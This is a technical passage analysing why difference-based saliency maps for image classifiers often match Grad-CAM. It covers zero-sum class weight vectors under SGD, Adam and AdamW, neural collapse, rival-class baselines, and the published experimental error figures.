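Turning the vector of channel weights by a small angle can still change the map a lot. Feature maps that have passed through a ReLU have no negative values, so a weight shared by all channels adds up across them, while weights of mixed sign largely cancel. Suppose there are 400 channels, the target weight is 0.05 in 210 of them and −0.05 in the other 190, and every feature map has the value 1 at some position. The single-logit map there is 20 × 0.05 = 1. An average rival vector with 0.005 in every channel is a tenth as long as the target's vector, and subtracting it turns the target's vector by only 6 degrees. But it contributes 400 × 0.005 = 2 at that position, so the difference is −1, which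 the ReLU sets to zero. A short average vector makes it likely that the difference map matches the single-logit map, but only an average of zero guarantees it.

### Why training makes the class vectors cancel

Training with softmax favours the zero-sum case. Take one training image with features h and correct class c. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector of class j is

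(p_j − 1) h if j = c, and p_j h otherwise.

These gradients sum over the classes to (Σ_j p_j − 1) h, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. For the picture with tabby, lynx and teapot, the three coefficients of h are −0.2946, 0.2595 and 0.0351. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient, so it moves the tabby vector towards h and the other two away from h by the same total amount. The sum of the three vectors therefore does not change.

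*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as a conservation law like those in physics. A common shift does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Only weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, changes the sum. With learning rate η and decay rate λ, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps.

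Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction on the last layer of a VGG-16 network as it learned Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The sums followed the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly, even though the formula doesn't include any information about the data. With a very high momentum of 0.99 (momentum carries part of each step into the next), the sums oscillated like a spring, also as predicted.

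Ridge-penalised multinomial regression, which statisticians have long used, is a one-layer version of the same model. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes fast algorithms for fitting it. The regression fits one coefficient vector w_j per class to fixed features and penalises the squared lengths of all C vectors, as in the formula in *Maximum a posteriori Threshold Genomic Prediction Model for Ordinal Traits*. At the minimum, the loss gradient for each class plus λw_j equals zero. Adding these C equations cancels the loss gradients and leaves λ Σ_j w_j = 0, so the coefficient vectors sum to exactly zero, whatever algorithm finds the minimum.

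Networks that keep training after they classify every training picture correctly approach a stricter pattern called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches of examples) with weight decay. The class weight vectors approached equal lengths and a pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), and vectors with exactly these properties sum to zero. For ImageNet, though, cosines that look close to the limit of −0.001 are weak evidence that the sum is near zero. If they averaged 0.009, which would look almost the same on a plot, the average class vector would be a tenth as long as a single one.

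Weight decay probably did little in the bird experiments. Eriksson and colleagues trained their network by SGD for 200 passes through about 6,000 pictures, with a learning rate of 0.001, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128. Over the resulting 9,400 or so steps, weight decay would have shrunk the sum of the class weight vectors by only about 5%, even though a momentum of 0.9 has roughly the effect of multiplying the learning rate by ten. But a network for 200 birds needs a new last layer, which usually starts from random numbers. Random vectors are nearly unrelated, so the average of 200 of them starts at about 0.07 of a typical vector's length, and SGD cannot increase it. On this estimate, subtracting the average false class changes the bird maps so little mainly because the random vectors nearly cancelled at the start and training preserved this.

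In a zero-sum network the logit gradients also sum to zero, so the gradient of the true logit equals minus the sum of the false-class gradients, as Piland and colleagues state. This equality results from training, though they attribute it to softmax outputs summing to one. When it holds, the summed false-class gradient is exactly as large as the true logit's, however confident the network is. This contradicts their inference that the false classes together contribute little when the true logit is far above the rest. The summed gradient becomes small only when the mean baseline divides it by C − 1.

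### How Adam breaks the cancellation

Many networks learn with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small gradients get relatively large updates. In the extreme case, every weight moves by the same amount, and its gradient determines only the direction. The coefficients −0.2946, 0.2595 and 0.0351, which add up to 0, then become −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. With 1,000 classes, the sum would be 998.

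*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) studied this in language models, whose classes are the roughly 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) that can come next. Adam's second moments were roughly proportional to how often each token occurs in the training text, so the updates for rare and common tokens had different scales and no longer cancelled. In nine combinations of model size and dataset size, the average vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical token's vector. If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosine between them would be 0.40 to 0.67, and subtracting the mean would turn a token's vector by about 39 to 55 degrees.

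Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moments with the average over the vocabulary, so the updates cancel again. The ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, and the models predicted text about as well as before or slightly better.

The choice of optimizer, like unequal class frequencies, can keep the class vectors from summing to nearly zero. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 3,900 training runs, nearly all on three collections of small pictures with ten equally frequent classes each. For one network trained on pictures of clothing, the paper's measure of the summed class vectors fell by more than 99.5% with SGD and by 81% with Adam, but roughly tripled with AdamW, a popular variant of Adam. Training ten times as long barely changed this.

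AdamW differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the result, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights directly. The argument from ridge regression suggests that if Adam settles at a minimum of the penalised loss, the summed vector is zero there. AdamW does not minimise that loss, so its weights can settle where the summed vector is large. Zhao and colleagues prove this for an idealised model with fixed features and an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients. In that model, when decay is applied directly to the weights, the summed vector grows to a limit proportional to C − 2 and inversely proportional to the weight decay.

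They also moved the weight decay step by step from the AdamW form to the Adam form. The sum shrank, while accuracy on new images hardly changed, as expected, since the sum does not affect the softmax output. The pattern was less clear in a small vision transformer, where the sum first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, under both optimisers.

### Sigmoid losses and fixed class vectors

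Some classifiers replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output σ(y_j) for each class. The coefficient of h in the gradient is σ(y_j) − 1 for the correct class and σ(y_j) for each of the others, and these coefficients need not sum to zero. If 1,000 outputs all start at 0.5, the coefficients add up to 499, and the first gradient step moves all 999 false-class vectors away from h.

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh add such outputs to a trained softmax network and compute the saliency maps from them. Their loss multiplies the correct class's term by 1 − 1/C and each false class's term by 1/C, so the gradients cancel when 1 − σ(y_c) equals the average output of the false classes. This is true at the start if all outputs are 0.5, but it may stop being true during training.

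Oh and Noh prefer sigmoid outputs because a common shift can brighten or dim a softmax network's map. But in their illustration, they add the shift to the weights of a trained network, and SGD with weight decay would gradually remove it. There is also less reason to subtract the mean in a sigmoid network. Each logit determines its own class's probability, and a common shift changes all the probabilities, so the average logit can contain evidence.

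Text-prompted classifiers take their class weight vectors from a text encoder, a network that turns a phrase such as "a photo of a tabby" into a vector. No training step acts on the vectors for a new list of classes, so neither the conservation law nor weight decay brings their sum to zero. Prompts that share most of their words may well have similar vectors. If all the classes had unit vectors with a pairwise cosine of 0.7, the average of 999 false-class vectors would have a length of 0.84, and subtracting it would turn the target's vector by 57 degrees.

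### A missing measurement

For standard image classifiers, the length of the average class weight vector divided by the typical length of a single one would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published this ratio. Kunin and colleagues plot the sums for individual features but do not compare them with the lengths of the class vectors. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only with Adam and AdamW, and their measure of the sum does not convert directly into this ratio. The cosines that Papyan and colleagues plot are too coarse for 1,000 classes.

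The calculation would take a few lines of code, since the weights of commonly used networks are public. ConvNeXt-Tiny would be a good first network to test. Piland and colleagues included it among the four ImageNet networks they used to compare mean maps with Grad-CAM, and its published training recipe uses AdamW, so there is no general reason to expect its class vectors to sum to zero.

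## How the number of classes enters

According to two papers on difference maps, the false classes matter more when there are more of them. Wang and Wang argue that with C classes, a method starting from one logit uses only 1/C of the information in the last layer, so it misses more as C grows. Piland and colleagues write that the false logits contribute more to the difference logit when there are many classes, and they choose their baseline partly for this reason.

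The rival weights q_j add up to 1 for every baseline, so 999 rivals together have the same total weight as the single rival in a two-class network. The number of classes can change the map only through the weighted average of the rival vectors. The length and direction of this average depend on how similar the classes are and how unequal the weights are. Extra classes affect both, and some of the effects bring the difference map closer to the single-logit map.

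### The angle between the two gradients

In a network that goes from average pooling straight to the last layer, the single-logit map uses the channel weights w_t, and the difference map uses w_t − r, where r = Σ_{j≠t} q_j w_j is the weighted average of the rival classes' weight vectors. The angle θ between w_t and w_t − r measures how far subtracting r turns the weight vector. Rescaling the map hides any change in the vector's length.

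To get a formula, suppose that all class weight vectors have length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine ρ. Because the rival weights add up to 1, w_t · r = ρ. In the squared length of r, each vector paired with itself contributes q_j², and the remaining pairs, whose products q_j q_k add up to 1 − Σq_j², contribute ρ each:

|r|² = Σq_j² + ρ(1 − Σq_j²).

It follows that

w_t · (w_t − r) = 1 − ρ,

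|w_t − r|² = 1 − 2ρ + |r|² = (1 − ρ)(1 + Σq_j²).

Dividing the first expression by the square root of the second gives

cos θ = √( (1 − ρ) / (1 + Σq_j²) ).

The sum of squares is easier to picture when inverted. We call N = 1/Σq_j² the effective number of rivals. It is 1 if one rival takes all the weight and C − 1 if all rivals count equally. For the picture with tabby, lynx and teapot, the log-sum-exp weights 0.88 and 0.12 give N = 1.27, so the baseline is close to a comparison with the lynx alone. In terms of N,

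cos θ = √( (1 − ρ) · N/(N + 1) ).

The number of classes does not appear in this formula. It can enter only through ρ and N.

### Classes spread as far apart as possible

The most symmetric arrangement of C class vectors is a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron. Its vectors have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. This is the arrangement that Papyan and colleagues saw networks approach in neural collapse. Putting ρ = −1/(C − 1) into the formula gives

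cos θ = √( C / ((C − 1)(1 + Σq_j²)) ).

For the mean baseline, Σq_j² is 1/(C − 1), and the cosine is 1 for every C because of the zero-sum property. For the max baseline, Σq_j² is 1, and the cosine is √(C/(2(C − 1))).

| Classes | Cosine, max baseline | Turn, max baseline | Turn with N = 2 | Turn with N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0° | – | – |
| 3 | 0.87 | 30° | 0° | – |
| 7 | 0.76 | 40° | 28° | – |
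| 200 | 0.71 | 45° | 35° | 17° |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 45° | 35° | 17° |

With the max baseline, two thirds of the turn is reached with three classes, and going from 7 classes to 1,000 adds less than 5 degrees. This is because the vectors of a simplex quickly approach right angles to each other as classes are added. Their pairwise cosine is −0.5 for three classes, −0.17 for seven and −0.001 for 1,000. If this were the only mechanism, the gap between the max map and the single-logit map would be nearly the same for a seven-class network as for an ImageNet network.

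Papyan and colleagues found that, in full neural collapse, the features of the training images in a class also shrink towards their class mean, and the centred class means line up with the class weight vectors. For an image exactly at its class mean, all the false logits are then equal. The log-sum-exp weights are therefore equal too, and the log-sum-exp baseline gives the single-logit map whatever the number of classes. The max baseline still selects just one of the C − 1 tied false classes. So in a collapsed network, N can be small only for images away from their class mean, as test images often are.

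Few networks in practical use are likely to be that symmetric. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse, including equally frequent classes, training well past zero errors, and no more classes than the number of features plus one. Most published training recipes include data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as mirroring), but Papyan and colleagues trained on ImageNet without it. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) trained a ResNet-152 with and without mirrored pictures. With mirroring, the network never reached 100% accuracy on its training set, and the collapse did not appear. Without mirroring, the measurements on ImageNet showed only moderate convergence, and the class centres were still grouped by broad category in the final epoch. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also notes that standard training does not enforce the pattern.

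### Too few features for a simplex

A regular simplex of C vectors needs at least C − 1 dimensions. The ImageNet network ConvNeXt-Tiny has 768 features, so its 1,000 class vectors cannot form one. As more classes share the same number of dimensions, neighbouring class vectors must eventually get closer together. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what happens then in an idealised model where all vectors have length 1, the features can take any position, and the softmax is so sharp that only the hardest comparison counts. In this model, the best class vectors maximise the smallest distance between any one vector and the convex hull of the others (the region that their weighted averages fill).

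With only two features, the solution spaces the class vectors evenly around a circle. The nearest rival is then 360°/C away, and subtracting its logit from the target's rotates the channel weights by 90° − 180°/C. That is 30° for three classes, 45° for four, 72° for ten and 88° for a hundred. The rotation keeps growing towards 90° as C increases, so in this case the number of classes has the effect that Wang and Wang, and Piland and colleagues, describe.

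But image classifiers have far more than two features. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for up to twice as many classes as features, vectors pointing along the coordinate axes in either direction give the best separation. Any two of these vectors are at right angles or opposite. ConvNeXt-Tiny is within this range, so a lack of room need not turn its max map by more than 45°, the same as in a simplex of 1,000 classes. Beyond this range, the number of features needed for a given separation grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of classes. Crowding in this sense is a problem for networks with millions of classes or very few features, but it cannot explain much at 1,000 classes.

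### Close rivals

Trained class vectors do have close neighbours, though, because some classes look alike. In a small experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two features on pictures of cars, cats, dogs and trucks. The theoretical model predicts four vectors at right angles, but not which class gets which. In all five training runs, the cat and dog vectors ended up next to each other. When they fixed the vectors in advance and put cat and dog on opposite sides, test accuracy was 89.95%, against 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. Keeping similar classes close seems to help the network, so there is no reason to expect training to spread the class vectors evenly.

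When one rival takes all the weight, the formula becomes

cos θ = √( (1 − ρ)/2 ),

where ρ is now the cosine between the target and that rival. The cosines with the other classes no longer matter.

| Cosine between target and rival | cos θ | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 72° |

The two class vectors and their difference form an isosceles triangle, so the turn is 90° minus half the angle between the class vectors. As the rival vector approaches the target vector, the two share almost everything, and their difference becomes nearly perpendicular to the target. In the network with the tabby, the tiger and the truck, the tabby and tiger vectors have a cosine of 7/9. The max baseline therefore turns the channel weights by 71° with only three classes, which is more than it would in a simplex with any number of classes.

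Equal lengths matter here. A rival vector 1.5 times as long as the target's turns the channel weights by 56°, even if the two vectors are at right angles.

The number of classes can affect a saliency map indirectly, by changing how close the nearest rival is. If the existing vectors stayed fixed, adding a class could bring the nearest rival closer but could not move it farther away. Large label sets also tend to split broad classes into narrower ones, as when "dog" becomes a list of breeds. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, so each breed has close rivals that a single "dog" class would not have. This effect depends on how finely the labels divide the world, which the number of classes measures only roughly. The 200 classes of a bird dataset may contain closer pairs than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

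Zhang and colleagues measured how close the class vectors are to each other for three datasets. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and computed the cosine between every pair of class vectors. For each class they sorted the cosines from highest to lowest, then averaged the sorted lists over the classes. The resulting curve starts high and drops, because most pairs have low similarity but each class has a few others that are much closer. A plain average over all pairs would hide these close rivals, which a max or log-sum-exp baseline is likely to select.

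Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, give some numbers for ImageNet. They studied how badly small, deliberate changes to an image confuse a classifier, and used the cosine between class vectors as a measure of visual similarity. In GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet network, 95% of the cosines were below 0.1, and the lowest was about −0.25. The other 5% amount to about 50 rivals for an average class. Some of them are unrelated things that look alike or appear in similar scenes:

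- yurt and alp have a cosine of 0.14, which means a turn of 49°
- brain coral and jackfruit have 0.23, or 52°
- eggnog and mixing bowl have 0.25, or 52°.

These turns are only 4 to 7 degrees larger than for unrelated classes. The pairs are probably not the closest in the network, since the full table of cosines also has a block of high values among the dog breeds. Still, on these figures, rivals with cosines of 0.8 may be rare in networks like GoogLeNet. The cosines were much the same in the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues compared, with an average variance across networks of 0.0006, or a typical difference of about 0.02.

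In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) confirm the grouping for ten newer ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, those of "holster" are weapons, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures. The exact order varies between networks, but the broad groups recur. Bersch et al. standardised each network's cosines before averaging them, so the published distances rank the neighbours but cannot be used in the formula.

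### Is the strongest rival also the closest?

The max baseline selects the false class with the largest logit, which need not be the one whose vector is most similar to the target's. The two coincide if the image's features point in the same direction as the target's vector, so that h = a·w_t for some positive a, and if all class vectors have length 1 and there are no constants. The logit of class j is then a·ρ_tj, where ρ_tj is the cosine between its vector and the target's, so the most similar false class has the largest logit among the false classes. For real images this holds only approximately, because the features also reflect other objects, the background and anything unusual about the picture.

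Several observations suggest that the approximation is often good. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) finds that class similarities estimated from the weights of vision networks account for many of the networks' mistakes. Some of the confused pairs make little sense to a person, such as toucan and green mamba, which share green markings. Mopuri and colleagues used DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class. In almost all of 10,000 pictures, this change swapped the network's first and second choices. They observed that the top-ranked classes were generally alike in appearance and meaning. For one picture, the first two choices were brain coral and jackfruit.

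Bersch and colleagues provide a harder test, because they removed the object from the picture and filled in the background. When a network then named the wrong class, its answer was among the 25 nearest neighbours of the missing object's class about a quarter of the time, compared with 2.9% for random matching. So the background alone tends to raise the logits of classes near the missing object's class. But about three quarters of the wrong answers were outside those 25 neighbours, so a difference map may well compare the target with a class whose vector is unrelated, which makes the turn 45° rather than 50° or 60°.

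### The extreme-value argument

Piland and colleagues connect the number of classes to the baselines by a different route, through the size of the largest false logit. They treat the C − 1 false logits as independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The more draws there are, the larger the largest is likely to be, and they give its expected value as

μ + σ√(2 log(C − 1)),

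up to an error that vanishes as C grows. They conclude that with many classes and widely spread logits, a baseline dominated by the largest logit makes the difference logit vary a lot and "yields noisy saliency maps". They recommend the mean baseline for ImageNet because its variance is only σ²/(C − 1).

The formula holds for Gaussian logits but not for every sub-Gaussian distribution (one whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's), although they state that it does. Uniformly distributed logits are sub-Gaussian, but their maximum never exceeds μ + 1.73σ, however many classes there are. Even for Gaussian logits, the error approaches zero slowly as the number of classes grows. The table compares the formula with the true expected maximum and gives the variances of the max and mean baselines.

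| Classes | Formula, above μ | True value, above μ | Variance of the maximum | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ | 0.68σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 7 | 1.89σ | 1.27σ | 0.42σ² | 0.17σ² |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ | 0.12σ² | 0.001σ² |

As the number of classes grows, the largest false logit rises but its variance falls, because with more draws it becomes more certain that at least one lands far out in the tail. The mean baseline varies less than the max baseline for any number of classes. If the target logit varies independently with the same variance σ², the difference logit at 1,000 classes has a variance of 1.12σ² with the max baseline and 1.001σ² with the mean baseline. The standard deviations differ by only about 6%, which is less than at seven classes.

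Piland and colleagues write that the mean version is approximately y_max − log(C − 1), where y_max is the largest false logit. They must mean the log-sum-exp baseline, since the mean contains no logarithm. Even for that baseline, the approximation holds only if one exponential outweighs all the others combined. For σ = 1 and 1,000 classes, it puts the baseline at 3.24 − 6.91, or 3.67 below μ, while the true value is about 0.5 above μ. The approximation would also put the log-sum-exp baseline below the mean baseline, which contradicts the ordering they give.

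For Gaussian logits, the largest one dominates the sum of exponentials only if σ is well above √(2 log(C − 1)), which is 3.7 for 1,000 classes. Their lemma requires the product σ√(log C) to be large. That product grows with the number of classes, but dominance depends on the ratio of σ to √(log C), which shrinks. Adding classes at a fixed σ therefore makes one false class less likely to dominate. For moderate σ, the variance of the log-sum-exp baseline is about (exp(σ²) − 1)/(C − 1). With σ = 1 and 1,000 classes, that is 0.0017, almost as low as the mean baseline's 0.001. So under the model's assumptions, variance is not a reason to prefer the mean.

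A more basic problem is that the argument concerns the value of the difference logit, while a saliency map shows its gradient. The gradient of the max baseline is the gradient of the largest false logit, however far that logit is above the others. After average pooling, the difference logit's channel weights are w_t − w_s, where s is the false class with the largest logit. These weights do not depend on the value of y_s as long as s stays the same.

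The argument for few classes has a similar gap. Piland and colleagues assume that the false logits of a seven-class network cluster tightly, and show that the log-sum-exp and mean baselines then differ by about σ²/2. But having seven classes doesn't make the logits cluster, and baselines that are close in value can still have noticeably different gradients. If σ is 0.1, the two baselines differ by about 0.005, but a typical rival weight differs from 1/(C − 1) by about 10%.

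The same model gives a better reason to expect unstable max maps when there are many classes. The average gap between the two largest false logits shrinks as classes are added, from 0.63σ with 6 false classes to about 0.29σ with 999. Near ties therefore become more common, and in a near tie the max baseline can switch from one false class to another. How much the map changes depends on how different the two classes are. Two breeds of terrier would give similar maps, but a lynx and a cushion might not.

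### How many rivals share the weight

The log-sum-exp baseline spreads its weight over the rivals according to their probabilities, so its effective number of rivals can be anywhere from 1 to C − 1. In terms of the probabilities,

N = (1 − p_t)² / Σ_{j≠t} p_j².

For independent Gaussian logits we can estimate it. By definition, N is the square of Σ exp(y_j) divided by Σ exp(2y_j), where both sums run over the rivals. The average of exp(y_j) is exp(μ + σ²/2), and the average of exp(2y_j) is exp(2μ + 2σ²). With C − 1 terms in each sum,

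N ≈ (C − 1)² exp(2μ + σ²) / ((C − 1) exp(2μ + 2σ²)) = (C − 1) exp(−σ²).

For σ = 1, this estimate gives about 37 effective rivals at 101 classes and 367 at 1,000. It holds only when the spread is moderate, roughly σ² < ½ ln(C − 1), or σ < 1.9 for 1,000 classes. It is too low when there are few rivals, because a small sample seldom contains the very large logits that make up much of the average of exp(2y_j). For six rivals at σ = 1, it gives 2.2, but six logits placed at their expected Gaussian positions give 3.7.

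In this model, extra classes push the log-sum-exp baseline towards the mean baseline. If the class vectors form a simplex and the logit spread σ is 1, the log-sum-exp baseline turns the channel weights by about 17° with 7 classes, 7° with 101 and 2° with 1,000. With this baseline, the false classes therefore matter less as C grows, contrary to the claim that they matter more. The max baseline's turn increases from 40° to 45° over the same range, because its effective number N is always 1. The logit spread also strongly affects the log-sum-exp baseline. At 1,000 classes, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 cuts its N from 367 to 105.

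Real logits are not independent draws, because the logits of similar classes rise and fall together. Suppose that on a picture of a tabby, five other kinds of cat each have a logit of 8 and the remaining 994 false classes each have a logit of 0. The effective number of rivals, N, is then 5.7. Doubling the number of unrelated classes raises N only to 6.4. Adding just one more cat, with a logit of 11, to the original label set has a larger effect and lowers N to 1.6.

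Spreading the weight across false classes also shrinks the turn less when those classes resemble the target. The general formula covers this case if all the classes that carry weight have the same cosine ρ with the target and with one another.

| Cosine ρ | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 35° | 18° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 52° | 45° | 34° | 30° |
| 0.5 | 60° | 55° | 48° | 45° |
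| 0.8 | 72° | 69° | 65° | 63° |

As with the mean baseline, rivals cancel one another when they are unrelated but not when they are close. With ten equally likely cat classes as rivals, at cosines of 0.8, the turn is still 65°, only 7° less than with one. The number of rivals sharing the weight therefore matters mainly when they are unlike the target.

### Does one logit use only 1/C of the information?

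Wang and Wang base their argument on the network's structure. All classes share the layers up to the features, and only the last, linear layer distinguishes between them. That layer has C weight vectors. A method that starts from y_t uses only one of them, so it loses (C − 1)/C of the layer's information, which is then also missing at the lower layers.

The share of class vectors a map uses is a poor guide to what the map loses. The max baseline uses two of the C vectors, or 0.2% of them at 1,000 classes, while the mean baseline uses all of them. Yet when the vectors form a simplex, the max baseline turns the channel weights by 45° and the mean baseline turns them by 0°. Wang and Wang's bird maps show the same thing. The ordinary map of a 200-class network leaves out 99.5% of the layer's class vectors, but adding the missing ones with equal weights left the map almost unchanged.

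If the class vectors of a two-class network sum to zero, then w_2 = −w_1 and w_1 − w_2 = 2w_1. Using w_1 alone therefore loses only a factor of 2, even though the count gives a loss of one half.

For networks of any size whose class vectors sum to zero, one can write out exactly what the single-logit map lacks. The rivals then add up to −w_t, so splitting each weight q_j into the equal share 1/(C − 1) and a remainder gives

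w_t − r = (C/(C − 1)) w_t − Σ_{j≠t} (q_j − 1/(C − 1)) w_j.

The first term is the single-logit map on a different scale. The sum at the end is what the single-logit map leaves out. It is zero if all rival classes count equally, and it grows as the weight concentrates on a few of them. A single class vector determines the sum of all the others but does not show which of them is close to the target, which a reader would want to know when the network hesitates between two classes. The argument is right that the single-logit map loses information, but the loss can be large with three classes and negligible with a thousand, because it depends on the rival weights and the similarity of the classes.

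### An angle between weights is not a distance between maps

The angles above describe only the channel weights, but the map also depends on the feature maps that those weights multiply. Suppose that a picture contains one object and every feature map has the same spatial pattern s(u), scaled by its own factor a_k. The map before the ReLU is then (Σ_k α_k a_k) · s(u). Turning the channel weights, even by 45° or 70°, changes only the sum in brackets, so the rescaled map stays the same as long as that sum is positive. If the sum becomes negative, the ReLU leaves a blank map. In the earlier example with 400 channels, by contrast, a turn of only 6° erased the map at one position. The angle therefore indicates roughly how much the map could change, but measuring the actual change requires computing the maps.

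For pixel maps, the formulas apply to the gradients g_j instead of the class vectors. The layers below the features stretch some directions and shrink others, so the cosine between two pixel gradients can differ greatly from the cosine between the corresponding class vectors. If the classes share the stretched directions, even dissimilar classes may have pixel gradients with a high cosine between them.

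The cosine ρ also changes under a common shift. In a simplex of 1,000 classes, adding the same vector of length 1, at right angles to all the class vectors, to each of them raises the cosine between any two classes from about 0 to 0.5. The differences w_t − w_j do not change, but the single-logit map does, and this alone increases the turn of the max baseline from 45° to 60° and that of the mean baseline from 0° to 45°. High cosines in a network trained with AdamW may therefore reflect a shared component rather than a resemblance between classes. Subtracting the average class vector before computing the cosines removes this ambiguity.

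## Experiments comparing difference maps with standard maps

*DiffGradCAM* has the fullest comparison of the maps themselves. Piland and colleagues took five validation pictures from each ImageNet class, 5,000 in all, and made Grad-CAM maps and difference maps of them with four trained networks. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, then computed the mean squared error (MSE) between the two maps, which is the squared difference averaged over the positions. They did the same for Grad-CAM++. The table shows the average MSE over the pictures ± the standard deviation.

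| Baseline | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Max | 0.085 ± 0.076 | 0.086 ± 0.077 | 0.094 ± 0.102 | 0.031 ± 0.042 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.062 ± 0.072 | 0.066 ± 0.074 | 0.085 ± 0.101 | 0.006 ± 0.022 |
| Mean, Grad-CAM++ | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Max, Grad-CAM++ | 0.006 ± 0.007 | 0.007 ± 0.008 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.036 ± 0.032 |
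| Log-sum-exp, Grad-CAM++ | 0.004 ± 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.008 ± 0.018 |

Only the mean map matches the standard map on all four networks. The standard deviations for the mean baseline are also below 0.001, so at most three of the 5,000 pictures can have an error of 0.05 or more. The match holds even for ConvNeXt-Tiny, so either training with AdamW left that network with a short average class vector, or the vector has little effect on the maps.

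Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, object that adding the same map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged. Their ContrastiveCAMs remove this freedom by subtracting the average map over all classes. They say their method differs from DiffGradCAM in starting from HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient. But in a network that goes from average pooling straight to the last layer, such as the ResNet-50 they use, the gradient is the same at every position, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map before the ReLU. The tiny error of the mean baseline on ResNet-50 therefore suggests that an ordinary ImageNet network has almost no common map to subtract, although softmax would allow one.

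### How large is an error of 0.085?

An MSE of 0.085 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of about this size can arise when two maps disagree completely about a small object, or when one map leaves out part of the edge of a large object. DenseNet's Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 = 49 positions. If two maps are each 1 at two positions and 0 elsewhere, with no bright position in common, they differ at four positions and the MSE is 4/49, or 0.082. The MSE is also 0.082 if one map is 1 at 20 positions and the other is 1 at only 16 of those 20.

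Piland and colleagues don't report how much maps differ by chance, such as the average error between the maps of two unrelated pictures. The closest comparison is their tampering test, in which they trained the networks to move their maps to the edges of the picture. This changed DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps by 0.102 and ResNet's by 0.232. Switching to the max baseline changes a DenseNet map nearly as much as the tampering did, and a ResNet map a little over a third as much.

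The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger, so the error must vary a great deal from picture to picture. As a rough illustration, suppose the log-sum-exp map differs from the standard map by one fixed amount on some pictures and not at all on the rest. The ResNet figures would then fit an error of 0.15 on 44% of the pictures, and the ConvNeXt figures an error of 0.09 on 7% of them. The real distribution is surely smoother, but the false classes may still matter on some pictures for ConvNeXt, even though its average error is only 0.006.

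On DenseNet, ResNet and Inception, the log-sum-exp errors are 72% to 91% of the max errors. If the weight were spread over many unrelated false classes, their contributions would largely cancel, so in these three networks most of the weight is probably on a few false classes or on a larger group of similar ones.

On ConvNeXt the log-sum-exp error is only 19% of the max error. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give all the false classes the same small probability, might explain this, because the log-sum-exp map becomes the mean map when the false classes are equally probable. ConvNeXt-Tiny's published recipe includes label smoothing, but so does Inception-v3's, and Inception has the largest error of the four networks, so something else about ConvNeXt must contribute.

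### Why Grad-CAM++ changes less

With Grad-CAM++, the max and log-sum-exp errors on DenseNet, ResNet and Inception are 13 to 35 times smaller than with Grad-CAM. The networks and pictures are the same for both methods, so the smaller errors do not mean that the rival classes matter less to the decision.

A more likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. Feature maps that have passed through a ReLU are also non-negative, so nothing cancels in the weighted sum, and the map tends to be bright wherever the network is active, regardless of which channels increase the class score. Changing the baseline changes the weights, but two such sums over hundreds of channels will often look alike.

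ConvNeXt is an exception, with slightly larger errors for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM, but this is consistent with the account above. Its last feature maps do not pass through a ReLU and can be negative, so terms can cancel even when all the weights are positive.

### Pictures on which the network hesitates

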